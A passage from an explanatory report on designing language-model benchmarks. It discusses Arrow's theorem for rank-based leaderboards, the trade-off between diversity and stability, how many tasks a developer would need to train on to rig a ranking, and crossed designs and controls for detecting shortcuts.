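The same limit applies to scoring errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between test items and the language models that judge the answers. With too few judges, no number of items is enough to reach a target level of reliability, because the same judges score every item and their errors affect all the scores.

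### Tasks as voters

Variety may also make a benchmark's overall ranking easier to change. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks. Others use only each task's ranking of the models, often to calculate a win rate, which is how often a model beats another model on a task.

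In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for rank-based benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No such benchmark can meet all four of these conditions:

- No single task always decides the overall order.
- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
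- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on which other models are present.
- The method works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Win rates break the third condition, as an example from Zhang and Hardt shows. The example ranks three models on nine tasks, then adds a fourth model. The original three keep the same order on every task.

| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
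|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before the fourth model arrives, Model 1 beats Model 2 on six tasks and Model 3 on four, for 10 wins. Model 2 also has 10 wins and Model 3 has 7. Zhang and Hardt divide by the number of tasks times the number of models, which gives win rates of 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27. Model 4 then loses to Model 1 on six tasks, to Model 2 on all nine and to Model 3 on two. The win rates become 16/36, 19/36 and 9/36, so Model 2 is now ahead of Model 1, although nothing about either has changed. (The paper prints 17/36 for Model 1, which is a miscount but leaves the order the same.)

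Arrow's theorem does not cover benchmarks that average scores, because averages use the size of the differences between models as well as their order. But a task on which scores vary widely can dominate an average, and a point gained on an easy task counts as much as a point gained on a hard one.

#### Measuring diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt define diversity as the amount of disagreement between the tasks' rankings. For *n* tasks and *m* models, it is

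*W* = 1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)).

Each model's total is the sum of its ranks over all the tasks, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. In the example with three models, the totals are 17, 17 and 20, so *S* is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and *W* is 0.96. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically, and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should not matter. For rank-based benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt searched for the set of lower-ranked models that would most change the order of the top 20% of models when added. For benchmarks that average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This moves all models' scores on a task closer together without changing their order, so it affects the overall ranking in the same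 way as giving that task less weight.

They measured both quantities on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use ranks. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive:

| | Correlation of diversity with the share of model pairs that swapped order | Correlation of diversity with the largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|
| Score-averaging benchmarks | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Rank-based benchmarks | 0.61 | 0.50 |

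Many of the rank-based benchmarks had missing scores, which Zhang and Hardt filled in with estimates, and they suggest that this may have weakened the correlation. They also included artificial benchmarks for comparison. The most stable of these repeated a single task 100 times, and the most diverse gave every model random scores. No real benchmark had a clearly better combination of stability and diversity than those on a straight line between these two.

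The Open LLM Leaderboard, with six benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could reverse the order of 54% of its model pairs. SuperGLUE, whose eight language tasks are more alike, had a diversity of 0.13, and the search could reverse 12% of pairs.

For benchmarks that average scores, much of this relationship is to be expected, because changing the tasks' weights can change the overall ranking only if the tasks rank the models differently. The search could also give one task 100 or more times the weight of another, which few people would call an irrelevant change. But even when no task could lose more than half of its weight, one of the 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard moved about 45 places.

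Zhang and Hardt found a trade-off between diversity and stable rankings, not between diversity and shortcut control. Neither of their measures can detect a shortcut. Ten tests that all reward the longest option would rank models in much the same way, so their diversity would be low and their ranking very stable. High diversity is not evidence of good variety either, because random scores have the highest diversity.

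Zhang and Hardt's result is compatible with Hardy and colleagues' finding that varied benchmarks made rankings more reliable, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and Hardt looked for the most damaging change to a fixed benchmark, while Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely a ranking from a few benchmarks would match one from many benchmarks of the same sort. A ranking from one narrow benchmark can be hard to disturb and still be a poor guide to other tasks.

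Neither problem affects an evaluator who only wants to know whether one model has one capability, since that doesn't require a ranking.

### Ways around Arrow's result

Arrow's fourth condition requires a method to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings follow patterns. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes patterns for which simple majority voting meets the other three conditions. In its main analysis, the voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, and each MMLU subject is a separate election.

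One of these patterns is called single-peaked. It means that the models can stand in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. On the subject of human aging, for example, three metrics ranked three models as follows:

- accuracy: B, A, C
- speed: C, A, B
- length of output: A, C, B

Each metric ranks a different option first, but none ranks A last, so all three rankings fit the line B–A–C and majority voting gives a consistent result. A beats B and C by two votes to one each, and C beats B by the same margin.

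The nine-task example has no such line, because each of the three models comes last on some task. Majority voting then produces a cycle, in which Model 1 beats Model 2 on six tasks, Model 2 beats Model 3 on seven, and Model 3 beats Model 1 on five.

Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from a version of MMLU. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the researchers' three patterns held for all 57 subjects. These patterns are sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to give a consistent ranking, which it did in 93.7% of the individual elections, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

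The good results came mainly from metrics that were nearly alike. When all the metrics were versions of accuracy, the models were single-peaked on every subject in 99% of combinations, compared with 33% when the metrics included speed or length. This work shows that consistent rankings are often possible but easiest to get when there is little variety. Its results are also more relevant to combining accuracy with speed than to combining different tests of reasoning.

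Another option is to stop looking for one ranking that suits everyone. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, treat users as voters. Their method chooses the top few models so that no large group of users would prefer a model that was left out. The usual ranking method did not meet this requirement on data from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

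### How many tasks a developer must train on

Variety can protect a benchmark against developers who train on its test items. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares such training to bribing voters. It calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to rank a given model first, assuming that the model then scores 100% on those tasks and its other scores don't change.

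Suppose a benchmark averages scores on 24 tasks and a model is 10 points behind the leader, so it needs 240 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 40% on four of the tasks, training on those four until it scores 100% would close the gap. Win rates are harder to manipulate this way, because even a huge gain on one task can only move the model to first place on that task.

These are the numbers of tasks needed for the median model:

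| Method of combining tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority voting | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Finding the cheapest set of tasks is also NP-hard under win rates, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary software solved the problem for both benchmarks.

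A developer whose model is already close to the top needs to train on fewer tasks to reach first place than the developer of the median model, which is far from it. Training on five subjects would be enough for 14% of the MMLU models to reach first place by average score and for 5% to reach it by win rate, though these figures are very uncertain because there are only 22 models.

Win rates are therefore the hardest of the four methods to rig by training, but adding a weaker model to the comparison can change the order of the top models. HELM, a widely used evaluation project, switched from win rates to average scores in one of its 2025 benchmarks, partly for that reason.

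All of these numbers apply to the case of separate shortcuts, where training on one task has no effect on the others. If a model learned one trick that worked on most of the 24 tasks, its developer would need to train on fewer than 22 of them.

### Designs that gain on both sides

A designer can get some of the benefits of both variety and control from the same items by using a crossed design, in which every kind of content appears in every format. Suppose there is money for 1,200 items on four subjects. If each subject has its own format, a low score could be due to the subject or the format. Crossing the four subjects with three formats gives 12 groups of 100 items. Each subject still has 300 items, so its average is about as precise as before, and the designer can now compare formats within a subject and subjects within a format. This also provides the scores required for a multitrait-multimethod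 matrix.

Crossing format with difficulty can reveal effects that no single format would show. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), models wrote school test items in several formats, and other models judged whether the items were good enough. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write hard items instead of easy ones, its pass rate fell by 10.8 points for fill-in-the-blank items but by only 1.9 points for multiple choice. A study of multiple-choice items alone would have suggested that difficulty hardly mattered.

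When testing every subject in every format is impractical, each subject can appear in just two formats, as long as the formats overlap across subjects. Four subjects and four formats make 16 combinations, but eight are enough to connect them all. The agent data that Hardy and colleagues used were partly crossed in this way, with one scaffold linking eight of the nine benchmarks. The disadvantage is that the results for the untested combinations remain unknown.

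A small crossed trial can also show how to use the rest of the budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used one to decide how to divide model calls among new MMLU questions, new prompt wordings and repeats. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using every call on new questions.

#### Controls on a sample of each task

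Designers don't need to alter every item to detect a strong shortcut. Altering 50 items from each of four tests would take about 3 to 10 hours in total at the speeds Gardner and colleagues reported. If a model scores 80% on a test's 50 original items and 40% on the altered ones, the drop is about 4.5 times the standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. A drop from 80% to 70% would be only about 1.2 times the standard error, and reliably detecting it would take roughly 300 altered items. A sample of 50 can therefore rule out that a model depends mainly on the suspected shortcut, but not that the shortcut raises its score slightly.

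Software can reduce the effort further when it can work out the new answers. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) altered questions about images automatically, using structured descriptions of what each image contained. People checked a sample of roughly 1,000 items, which took about six hours in total. Gardner and colleagues warn that this is difficult for most tasks, because a program usually can't generate the right answers unless it can already do the task.

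#### Tests that break the likeliest shared shortcut

New tests help most when they differ in the feature that a shortcut would exploit. *BenchScope* (2026) selects tasks automatically by adding whichever task most increases the number of separate patterns in the results. For 50 tasks selected this way from a programming benchmark, its measure of diversity reached 37.8, compared with 4.2 for a random choice. But this method won't necessarily choose a task that blocks a particular shortcut. A designer who suspects that models benefit from answer options can add a test without them.

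The budget example shows how much this can help. Suppose that all the multiple-choice tests share one set of faults, all the typed-answer tests share another, and the two sets don't overlap. A controlled test still costs as much as two plain ones, so every design below costs the same.

| Tests, all passed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Four plain multiple-choice | 4.1 | 80% |
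| Three plain multiple-choice, one plain typed | 15.5 | 94% |
| Two plain multiple-choice, two plain typed | 21 | 95% |
| Two controlled multiple-choice | 23 | 96% |
| Two plain multiple-choice, one controlled typed | 33 | 97% |
| One controlled multiple-choice, one controlled typed | 54 | 98% |

Replacing one multiple-choice test with a typed one nearly quadruples the ratio without using more resources. Two plain tests in each format are almost as good as two controlled tests in one format, and a controlled test in each format is better than either.

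The designer still has to guess correctly which shortcut the tests share. If models were relying on memorised questions instead of cues in the options, changing the format might not help. Before committing the budget, the designer can inform this guess with a few simple checks, such as hiding the questions from a model or running an agent that does nothing. These checks require no new items and work on many tests at once. If they reveal the same weakness in several tests, the designer should control for that weakness.
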